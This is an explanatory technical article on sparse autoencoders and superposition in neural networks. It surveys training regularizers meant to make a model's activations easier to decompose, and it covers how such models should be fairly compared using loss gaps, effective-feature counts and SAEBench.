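# Training neural networks so that sparse dictionaries fit them better

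## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the idea of helping them during training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to split that activity into separate parts that a person can understand. The split is imperfect, so the larger network performs worse when the SAE's reconstruction of the activity replaces the original. Most work tries to build a better SAE. A smaller line of research keeps the larger network's architecture but changes its training, so that the finished network's activity is easier to split.

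### Features and superposition

A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own list at every layer. In Pythia-70M, a small model often used in research, the main list has 512 entries. In layers that apply an activation function to each entry separately, the entries are called neurons.

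A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Researchers usually assume that each feature has a direction in the space of activations. If the features take values $f_1, \dots, f_d$ on some input, and their directions are $w_1, \dots, w_d$, the activation vector is

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i .$$

The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

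The definition of "feature" is not settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three options: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues had the third in mind when writing, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular. As a result, nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against.

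A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles, however, grows exponentially with $n$. Superposition is the use of that extra room: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. The price is interference. Suppose the directions have length one, and a later layer reads feature $i$ by projecting $h$ onto $w_i$. It gets

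$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle ,$$

and the second term is leakage from every other feature that happens to be active. If features are rare, that sum has few nonzero terms on any one input, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can cut off some of what remains.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in a network with five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

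Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show why the nonlinearity matters with an even smaller case, two features in a single dimension. Both features are nonnegative and they point in opposite directions, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ equals $f_1$ whenever $f_2$ is zero, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ equals $f_2$ whenever $f_1$ is zero. Errors arise only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$ if each is active independently with probability $p$. As $p$ shrinks, the share of variance this readout recovers approaches 100%, while the best linear readout still recovers only half.

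These results come from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. That large models use superposition is still mostly an inference, though a widely held one.

### Polysemantic neurons are a different thing

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, are very common. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to explain GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons with short descriptions written by GPT-4. Only 5,203 of the descriptions, under 2%, captured more than half of their neuron's variance.

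Superposition makes some polysemantic neurons unavoidable because there are more features than neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, with two neurons and two features pointing along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions are orthogonal and don't interfere. A single rotation gives each feature its own axis, which is impossible when features outnumber dimensions.

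In the post's less obvious example, a small ReLU network multiplies $x$ by $y$ by approximating $(x+y)^2$ and $(x-y)^2$ and taking the difference. One of its neurons fires when either $x$ or $y$ is large, so someone inspecting it may call it polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. The post does not demonstrate such cases in real language models, and its guess is that superposition causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity seen there.

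A training penalty might rotate the features until they line up with neurons. That would make the neurons easier to read but would help an SAE little, because an SAE can learn features in any direction and fits a rotated copy of the activations equally well. In the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer block adds its output, the individual axes have no special status.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

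If activations really are sums of a few feature directions out of a large stock, then recovering the stock is a known mathematical problem, sparse dictionary learning. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to language models by running text through a trained model, collecting the activation vectors $x$, and training a one-layer autoencoder to rebuild them. The form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used as their baseline is

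$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

The first equation, the encoder, turns $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries should be zero. The decoder then adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each scaled by its entry in $z$, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Those columns are the dictionary. An entry of $z$ together with its column is called a latent. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses this term to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features it is supposed to find.

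Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus $\alpha$ times the sum of the latents' activations. The second term pushes latents towards zero. It needs a guard, because the SAE could also lower it by making the dictionary directions longer and the activations smaller, so Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every direction. The term also has a side effect: it shrinks the latents that ought to be active. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a TopK encoder,

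$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone. The JumpReLU version in Gemma Scope 2 instead learns a threshold for each latent and penalizes the number of active latents directly.

None of these losses includes a term for features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, stress that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is different from recovering the model's structure. In the extreme case given by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each possible one, but a reader would learn nothing from it.

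### L0 and the loss gap

Two numbers describe how well an SAE does by its own standards. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, $\mathbb{E}\lVert z \rVert_0$. The loss gap is the harm to the model when reconstructions replace its real activations:

$$\text{loss gap} = \mathrm{CE}(x \to \hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x),$$

where CE is the model's cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Other names for the same quantity are "delta LM loss" and "splice cost".

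There is a tradeoff between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. An SAE that may use only one latent per token can match only one direction in $x$ and loses everything else, while each further latent can remove some of the remaining error. As L0 approaches the width of the layer, reconstruction becomes trivial because that many directions can span the whole space, but the reader then has about as many numbers to interpret as before. A loss gap therefore means little without the corresponding L0. McDougall and colleagues fix the dictionary size, train SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plot the loss gap against L0. A real improvement in either the SAE or the model shifts this curve, giving a smaller gap at the same L0 or a lower L0 at the same gap.

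Reconstruction error alone is a poor measure of how well an SAE fits a model's activations. Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, and the SAEs failed to explain 33% of the variance outside it.

### What the reconstructions lose

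The same paper reports loss gaps for nine open models, using TopK SAEs on the middle layer with 64 active latents per token. The gaps range from 0.08 nats in Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 in Pythia-6.9B, or a rise in perplexity of about 8% to 27%. These SAEs were only four times as wide as the layer, and wider ones usually do better.

Much wider SAEs still lose a lot of the model's performance, at least judging by the largest one in Gao and colleagues' 2024 paper, which had 16 million latents and was trained on OpenAI's GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By this measure, anyone who studies GPT-4 through this SAE is studying a much weaker model. The compute comparison is more informative than an older metric, on which the same SAE scores 98.2%. That metric counts the loss with the activations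 set to zero as 0% and the original loss as 100%. Zeroing the activations damages a model so badly that even a weak reconstruction scores well.

Bigger dictionaries might not close the gap entirely. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error at a fixed number of active latents. Their scaling curves also fitted much better when they included a constant term for error that more latents would not remove. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or in the extreme case plain noise. If so, some of the error comes from the activations the SAE is trained on.

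Some of the loss gap certainly comes from the SAE. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the gap from 0.115 to 0.065 nats without changing the model. In the other eight models, it removed between 0.6% and 11% of the gap. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap a better SAE could remove, and the case for changing the model's training depends on the part it could not.

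### Changing the objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower a task loss, which for a language model is the cross-entropy. Most of the proposals add a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta).$$

$R$ is a regularizer, a quantity that is low when the network has some property other than being good at its task, and $\lambda$ sets its price. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. If $\lambda$ is too large, the network gives up performance to satisfy $R$. The bet is that many settings of the weights reach about the same task loss, that some of them are much easier to decompose than others, and that a moderate $\lambda$ steers training towards those. $R$ can act on several things:

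- Activations. The sum of their absolute values is the simplest choice, and it pushes most neurons to zero on any given input.
- Weights. Weight decay penalizes their squares and keeps them small, while a penalty on absolute values tends to drive many of them to zero.
- Connections. Here the price of a weight depends on where it sits, so that links between distant neurons, or between different groups of neurons, cost more than local ones.
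- The error of an SAE that trains at the same time. $R$ is then $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$, summed over the layers that have an SAE, and its gradient changes the model as well as the SAE.

A related approach starts from a trained model and a trained SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) inserts the SAE into the model and trains a small set of additional weights in the model to bring its predictions closer to those it made without the SAE.

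These methods keep the standard architecture but change what training optimizes, which places them between ordinary dictionary learning and interpretable-by-design models. In the standard recipe for dictionary learning, which *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, the base model stays frozen while the SAE trains. Even the end-to-end variant in Gemma Scope 2, which passes gradients through the language model, uses them to update only the SAE. Interpretable-by-design models replace parts of the network. For example, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) put a layer of labelled concepts between a transformer and its output.

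Whatever $R$ measures, it is only a proxy for how easy a network is to decompose, and training can often lower it without making the network any easier to decompose. For example, if the activations of a ReLU layer are halved and the weights that read from them are doubled, the sum of absolute activations halves but the network computes the same function. Shrinking the activations also lowers a squared reconstruction error, so *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, which trained a small language model together with its SAEs, had to rescale the error by the size of the activations.

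Rescaling can't fix every shortcut, and the same post acknowledges that a model could improve both L0 and the loss gap while becoming harder to understand, by packing several features into each latent. The researchers saw no sign of this in the features they worked with. They also discarded the SAEs from training and fitted new ones to the finished weights, so the gains they report don't depend on keeping the original SAEs. That check would not catch features that the model had merged, because they would be merged in a new SAE too.

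## What makes activations easy or hard to decompose

How well an SAE can do depends partly on the activations it has to split. Suppose a layer has $d$ dimensions and represents $m$ features. Put the feature directions, each of length one, side by side as the columns of a matrix $W$. An activation vector is then $h = Wf$, where the code $f$ lists the value of every feature on that input. The difficulty of getting from $h$ back to $f$ depends on:

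- $k$, the number of features active at once, which is the number of nonzero entries in $f$;
- $\mu$, the coherence, which is the largest overlap between any two feature directions, $\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |\langle w_i, w_j\rangle|$;
- $m$, the number of features, compared with $d$.

It also depends on whether activations are sparse sums of fixed directions in the first place.

### When only one sparse code fits

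If $m$ is larger than $d$, infinitely many codes produce the same $h$, so knowing every feature direction is not enough on its own to determine $f$. Requiring the code to be sparse narrows the options but may still leave more than one. For example, take four feature directions in three dimensions, proportional to $(1,0,1)$, $(-1,0,1)$, $(0,1,1)$ and $(0,-1,1)$. The first two add up to $(0,0,2)$, and so do the last two, so an activation along $(0,0,1)$ could come from either pair.

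Low coherence rules this out. Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, give the same $h$. Their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries and $W$ maps it to zero, so some set of $2k$ columns of $W$ must be linearly dependent. Now write down the inner products of those columns with each other. This table has ones on its diagonal and entries no larger than $\mu$ in size everywhere else. If the other entries in each row add up to less than one, which $(2k-1)\mu < 1$ ensures, the table is an invertible matrix and the columns are independent after all. So the two codes cannot both exist if

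$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

In the four-direction example $\mu$ is 1/2. The condition therefore guarantees a unique code for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$, where the ambiguity appeared.

Finding the sparsest code that reproduces $h$ exactly is NP-hard in general. But *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) proves that, under the same condition that makes the sparsest code unique, it is also the exact code with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is easy to compute. The sparsity term in the original SAE loss is a looser version of this minimization.

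Coherence can't be zero when $m$ exceeds $d$. The Welch bound sets a floor:

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

For a layer with $d = 64$ and $m = 512$ features, the floor is about 0.117, and the guarantee covers $k$ up to 4 at best. With $m = 128$, the floor drops to about 0.089 and $k$ can reach 6. As $m$ grows, the floor levels off at $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.125 here.

### Typical cases are much easier

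These limits are low because they must hold for the worst possible combination of $k$ features. No worst-case guarantee based on $\mu$ alone can allow a higher limit, a proof that *Compressed Sensing Matrices from Fourier Matrices* (2013) credits to Cai, Wang and Xu. Most combinations are much easier to recover. Bruckstein and colleagues tested a random matrix with 100 rows and 200 columns, whose coherence of 0.424 guarantees recovery only for $k = 1$, and two standard algorithms recovered the right code for every $k$ up to 26.

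For random directions, and $m$ much larger than $d$, Bruckstein and colleagues give the point at which typical recovery starts to fail as roughly

$$k \approx \frac{d}{2\ln(m/d)}.$$

With $d = 64$ and $m = 512$ this is about 15, nearly four times the guaranteed figure.

Coherence is also a pessimistic measure because a single pair of directions determines it. The opposite-facing pairs in the toy networks have $\mu = 1$, so the guarantee covers nothing, yet a ReLU can usually separate them if both features are rare. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the difficulty in practice depends on how often overlapping features occur together, so a rare feature can have a direction close to those of other rare features without causing much interference. Language models probably fall between the random case and the worst case, since related features may well have similar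 directions and appear in the same text.

These results all assume that $W$ is known. An SAE's task is harder because it has to learn $W$ and produce codes with a single layer instead of a search.

### What a regularizer could change

Real activations also contain some error $e$, so that $h = Wf + e$. Suppose $e$ has length at most $\delta$, and someone finds the sparsest code that reproduces $h$ to within $\delta$. Bruckstein and colleagues give a bound on how far this code, $\hat f$, can be from the true one:

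$$\lVert \hat{f} - f \rVert_2^2 \leq \frac{4\delta^2}{1 - \mu(2k-1)}.$$

With $d = 64$, $m = 512$, $k = 4$ and the lowest possible coherence, the right-hand side is about $22\delta^2$. Cutting $m$ to 128, with coherence at its new minimum, lowers it to about $11\delta^2$. Halving $k$ instead lowers it to about $6\delta^2$. Cutting $m$ also helps less in the typical-case formula, because $m$ appears there only inside a logarithm. When a regularizer could target any of these quantities, lowering $k$ looks most effective.

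Penalizing activations may not lower $k$, because the penalty acts on active neurons and one feature may be spread over several neurons. Training can reduce the penalty by activating fewer features on each input, which lowers $k$, or by concentrating each feature in fewer neurons, which helps an SAE only if the features' directions also overlap less.

Penalties that drive weights to zero can lower the coherence $\mu$. If every feature direction has eight nonzero entries of equal size, two features with no neurons in common don't overlap, and two that share one neuron overlap by 1/8. Sparse weights can bring coherence closer to the Welch bound but not below it. Weight decay would more plausibly reduce the number of features $m$. A network needs weights to write a feature and to read it, and if the feature hardly lowers the task loss, that reduction may be smaller than the added penalty on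 those weights.

Penalties on connections between groups of neurons could make decomposition easier or harder. If the 64 neurons are divided into four separate groups of 16, with 128 features in each, features in different groups no longer overlap. Within each group, however, the Welch floor rises to about 0.235, and the guarantee covers only two active features. That makes eight in total if they are spread evenly, compared with any four in the undivided layer. But if features that tend to occur together end up in the same group, the division could make decomposition harder.

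Training an SAE alongside the model can change $k$, $\mu$ and $m$, since both terms of the SAE's loss depend on the model's activations. The SAE has a fixed number of latents, so features that don't fit in its dictionary add to the error, and training can remove that error by removing those features from the model. In contrast, fine-tuning a finished model around a fixed dictionary can reduce the loss gap by making later layers less sensitive to reconstruction errors, while leaving all three quantities unchanged.

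Lowering $m$ can make a dictionary fit better, but the model then represents less. The toy network that kept only two of its five features had zero coherence, and a dictionary could fit it perfectly, but it had lost the other three features. Rare features are the easiest to keep in superposition, so they are likely to be the first lost when training discourages overlap. Their absence could be hard to notice in a language model, because each one contributes little to the average loss.

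### Why the same data can give different dictionaries

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds often learn different latents, even ignoring their order, so the activations don't fully determine their own decomposition. In statistical terms, the model is not identifiable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than ReLU SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

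According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, frequent and semantically clear features tend to reappear across dictionary training runs, while rare or context-specific ones often don't. One likely reason is that a dictionary with too few latents for all the features has to leave some out, and which rare ones it leaves out depends on chance.

Some of the disagreement between independently trained dictionaries comes from how the SAE is trained rather than from the activations. *Aligned Training* (2026) adds a constraint that ties each latent's encoder weights to its dictionary direction. This made the dictionaries more alike on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

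Even two runs that agree on the dictionary may disagree about which latents are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen; in the four-direction example above, one SAE could consistently report the first pair and another the second. They also prove a positive result. Two SAEs must nearly agree on both dictionary and codes if:

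- both reconstruct the activations accurately;
- the directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to orthogonal;
- the data contain varied combinations of features, so that no two features always appear together.

A regularizer could help with accuracy and orthogonality, but variety has to come from the data and from what the model does with it. Zhao notes that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

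Nelson and colleagues then tested improved SAEs, starting with synthetic data. Each data point was a sum of 40 directions drawn from 4,096 random ones in 768 dimensions. For those sizes, the worst-case guarantee stops at $k = 15$, even with the lowest possible coherence. The improved SAEs allowed negative latents, penalized overlap between directions active together, and used an encoder that refined its answer over five steps. Pairs of these SAEs from separate runs agreed on 99.7% of active latents, measured as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Ordinary TopK SAEs agreed on 11%, but they were at a disadvantage because the synthetic features could take negative values and their latents could not.

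They used the same dictionary size and sparsity on activations from Pythia-160M, which also have 768 dimensions:

| SAE | Average similarity of matched directions | Agreement on active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latents may be negative | 0.87 | 63% |
| Also penalizes overlap | 0.86 | 53% |
| Also refines codes in steps | 0.80 | 38% |

The version that nearly solved the synthetic problem reconstructed Pythia's activations best but was the least stable. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to optimization. But we would also expect this contrast between the synthetic data and Pythia if Pythia's activations are not sums of 40 directions from a set of 4,096. In that case, some of the instability comes from the model itself, and changing how the model is trained might reduce it.

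### Structure that is not a sparse sum

There is evidence that activations are at least roughly sparse sums of features. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) built a measure of sparsity from the sparse coding loss. On synthetic data, it matched the true number of active features up to about 20. By this measure, the token embeddings of several small language models were much sparser than random Gaussian vectors, and so were activations at every layer of four BERT models. However, the test can miss sparsity when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sums of features then start to look Gaussian.

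Some structure doesn't fit a sparse dictionary well. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. A circle takes up two dimensions, and no rotation splits it into two independent features or into two that are never active together. Two directions could span the plane, but most points on the circle would then need both, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE instead tends to place many latents around the circle, each covering a short arc. The data doesn't determine where each arc begins and ends, so different training runs can divide the circle differently, even if its coherence with other features is lowered.

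Dense variables cause a similar problem. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out the best dictionary for a single number that varies from input to input. If the number is at its minimum on more than half of inputs, one latent is enough. Otherwise, the best dictionary has two latents pointing in opposite directions. Other researchers had found pairs like this in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, with each latent active on 10% to 50% of tokens. If a model needs some quantity on every token, a sparsity penalty can't make it rare without removing information the model uses.

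Hierarchical features are more troubling because an SAE can fail to recover them even when the activations are sparse sums of them. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have orthogonal directions, and "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. Representing a labrador with both latents at strength 1 adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reproduces the same vector at strength $\sqrt{2}$, which adds only about 1.41. The SAE's loss therefore favors a dictionary with one latent for labradors, another for all other dogs, and none for dogs in general. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary can never contain a latent that is active only when another one is, whatever the angle between them, unless their directions coincide. He checked about 3,700 latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no pair that violated this result. So even if a regularizer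 made every pair of features orthogonal, an SAE with this loss would still wrongly split "dog" into labradors and other dogs.

A strong enough penalty might eliminate circles and dense variables, but the model may depend on them. When Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found that the models use them to calculate with days and months, such as finding which day comes a given number of days after another. Without the circles, a model would have to do this calculation another way or lose the ability.

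## Measuring whether a model has become easier to decompose

Researchers have no list of true features to check against, so they can't tell from one model alone whether a regularizer has made it easier to decompose. They can compare it with a second model that differs only in the regularizer. If inserting SAEs degrades the regularized model less, that is evidence that the regularizer helped, provided nothing else explains the difference.

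### Matched pairs of models

A fair comparison has five steps:

1. Train pairs of models. Both models in a pair start from the same random weights and see the same data in the same order, but only one has the regularizer. Repeat this with several random seeds.
2. Match the two models on task loss.
3. Fit a new SAE to each finished model, using the same layer, SAE architecture, dictionary size and training data.
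4. Repeat the fitting at several levels of sparsity.
5. Plot the loss gap against L0 for each model and compare the whole curves.

Pairing helps because two models trained from different seeds differ even without a regularizer. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar design to compare ways of training SAEs on GPT-2 small. It fixed the strength of its new loss term before training three pairs of SAEs, then evaluated the pairs on held-out activations. A regularizer's weight $\lambda$ should also be fixed in advance. Trying ten values of $\lambda$ and reporting the best curve will overstate the gain, unless fresh pairs are trained at the chosen value.

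The two models must be matched on task loss because a worse model has less performance to lose, which can make its loss gap smaller. A network with random weights predicts so badly that replacing its activations hardly changes its loss, so its gap is close to zero at any L0. If the ordinary model reaches a loss of 3.00 nats and the regularized one reaches 3.02, researchers can train the regularized model longer until it reaches 3.00, or train another ordinary model on less data so that it ends at 3.02. A complete shorter run is a better match than a checkpoint from the middle of a long run, where the learning rate is usually still high.

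The new SAEs in step 3 are refitted dictionaries, meaning they were not used in training the model. An SAE trained alongside the model can't replace them, because the two may have co-adapted.

For step 4, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) recommends L0 values from 20 to 200. In its tests, seven kinds of SAE differed clearly in how well they preserved the model's predictions below an L0 of about 100, but most did about equally well between 100 and 500. Similarly, a regularizer might help only when few latents are active. If the two models' curves cross, neither model is easier to decompose at every sparsity, and the result of a comparison at only one L0 would depend on which value the researcher picked.

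### Baselines and activation scale

Each model's loss gap should be measured relative to that model's own loss without an SAE. Suppose SAEs with an L0 of 64 raise the ordinary model's loss from 3.00 to 3.20, and the regularized model's from 3.02 to 3.10. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.08. Subtracting the ordinary model's 3.00 from 3.10 would give 0.10, which combines the SAE's error with the 0.02 increase caused by the regularizer. The 0.02 increase affects everyone who uses the model, while the 0.08 increase occurs only when someone studies the model through an SAE.

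The loss with the SAE in place is also worth reporting. Here it is lower for the regularized model (3.10) than for the ordinary model (3.20). If the regularizer had instead raised the model's own loss to 3.15, and the SAE had raised it further to 3.23, the gap between those two losses would still be 0.08, but the regularized model would predict worse than the ordinary model when each runs with its SAE in place.

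SAEBench reports loss recovered, the older metric, which counts the loss with zeroed activations as 0% and the loss with the original activations as 100%. It is misleading for comparing models, because zeroing raises the loss more in some models than in others. For example, two models might each have a normal loss of 3.00 that rises to 3.20 with SAE reconstructions. If zeroing raises the loss to 10 in one and 7 in the other, the first scores 97% and the second 95%, although their SAEs increase the loss by the same amount.

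Activation scale can also distort the comparison, because a regularizer can multiply a layer's activations by some number $c$ without changing what the model computes. If the SAE scales its latents and reconstructions to match, its loss becomes

$$c^2\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha c\lVert z\rVert_1 = c^2\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\alpha}{c}\lVert z\rVert_1\right).$$

Halving the activations therefore has the same effect as doubling the sparsity coefficient $\alpha$. The SAE will use fewer latents and reconstruct less accurately, even though the model's features have not changed. TopK SAEs have no $\alpha$, but a learning rate that works well at one scale may still work badly at another.

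The remedy is to divide each layer's activations by their typical length before fitting the SAE, then multiply the reconstructions by the same number before putting them into the model. If one direction dominates the activations, as in Qwen-2.5-7B, it determines their typical length, so researchers should remove that direction first and add it back afterwards.

Lamsiyah and colleagues add that comparisons should use the same procedure for inserting reconstructions. For example, replacing one layer's activations degrades the model's performance less than replacing every layer's at once. They also advise recording how the SAE normalizes its dictionary directions, because this changes the size of the latents' activations.

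### Effective features

The loss gap measures how well an SAE fits a model but not how much superposition the model uses. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the amount of superposition from the activations of an SAE's latents. They first add up each latent's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}.$$

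Here $z_{i,s}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on input $s$, so $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of all activation. The number of effective features, $F$, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and $\psi$ is the number of effective features per neuron in a layer with $N$ neurons:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

Take an SAE with four latents whose shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is

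$$0.5\ln 2 + 0.25\ln 4 + 2(0.125\ln 8) = 1.75\ln 2 \approx 1.213,$$

so $F = 2^{1.75} \approx 3.36$. With equal shares, $F$ would be 4, and with all the activation in one latent it would be 1. An $F$ of 3.36 means that activation is about as spread out as it would be over 3.36 equally used latents. If the layer has two neurons, $\psi$ is about 1.68. Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the number of neurons the layer would need to avoid interference, so a $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition.

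The researchers tested the measure on 100 toy models, each representing 20 features with 5 neurons. The models differed in how rarely the features were active, and therefore in how much superposition they used. The researchers computed reference values from each toy model's own weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on its activations and calculated $\psi$ from the SAE alone. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 when applied to the SAEs, although the correct values were between 1 and 4.

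A high correlation shows that the measure ranks models well, but $\psi$ could still be too high or too low for all of them. Its value also depends on the SAE. Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three small parity tasks, which limit how many meaningful features there can be. They varied the dictionary from half the layer's width to 16 times its width:

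- With an L1 coefficient of at least 0.1, $F$ leveled off as the dictionary grew.
- With a coefficient of 0.01, it kept growing, because the SAE split single features into ever finer pieces.
- With a coefficient of 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

They therefore recommend using $F$ only to compare networks analyzed with identical SAE settings.

Comparing regularized models under identical SAE settings requires the same activation scale, because the same L1 coefficient acts more strongly on smaller activations. The dictionary directions should also have the same length, because a longer direction reduces its latent's share of the total activation. The SAEs should have the same L0 as well. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that sparser SAEs concentrated more of their activation in a few latents for 17 of the 18 combinations of dictionary size and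 SAE type that they examined on GPT-2 small. A sparser SAE could therefore give a lower $F$ for the same model.

Even under ideal conditions, $F$ leaves out much of what makes decomposition hard. Four latents that are always active together give the same $F$ as four that are active one at a time, if their total activations are the same. Yet the number of features active at once strongly affects whether an SAE can recover them. $F$ also does not depend on the angles between directions. It is closer to a count of features, weighted by how much the model uses them, so it can fall because a model represents less. In the parity experiments, for example, dropout lowered accuracy along with $F$, while in image classifiers adversarial training could raise or lower $F$.

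### SAEBench

Neither the loss gap nor $F$ shows whether the latents are useful to a researcher. SAEBench tests this more directly, with seven tasks that use the latents to find, explain or change something in the model. Its eighth measure is loss recovered. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the noise in five of the seven tasks by evaluating one SAE five times with different random seeds. The last column gives the smallest difference between two scores that is unlikely to be noise, if each score comes from a single evaluation.

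| Task | What it measures | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as sentiment, from one latent | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about something, such as a city's country, and leaves its other facts alone | 0.004 |
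| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing 10 latents corrects a classifier that relies on gender to predict profession | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing 50 latents tied to one class harms only the classifier for that class | 0.083 |
| Feature absorption | How often a latent for a general property fails because a more specific latent has taken over | Not measured |
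| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects | Not measured |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and found that the ones with the best loss gaps were often not the best at these tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries, preserved the model's predictions slightly less well than some rivals but did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard the curve of fidelity against sparsity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. Likewise, an improved curve is not enough to show that a model has become easier to decompose.

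SAEBench compares SAEs trained on the same model. Using it to compare different models is harder because most of its tasks assume that the model represents the relevant concepts well. Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage at removing spurious correlations in Gemma-2-2B but none in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model representing concepts such as professions less well. A regularizer that weakens the model's representation of a concept would also lower these scores, even if the SAE fits the model better.

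Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers that use an SAE's latents with classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Suppose the SAE-based classifier for a concept is five points less accurate on the regularized model than on the original model. If the direct classifier is also five points less accurate, the model itself probably represents the concept less clearly. If the direct classifier is as accurate as before, the dictionary is missing information that is still in the activations.

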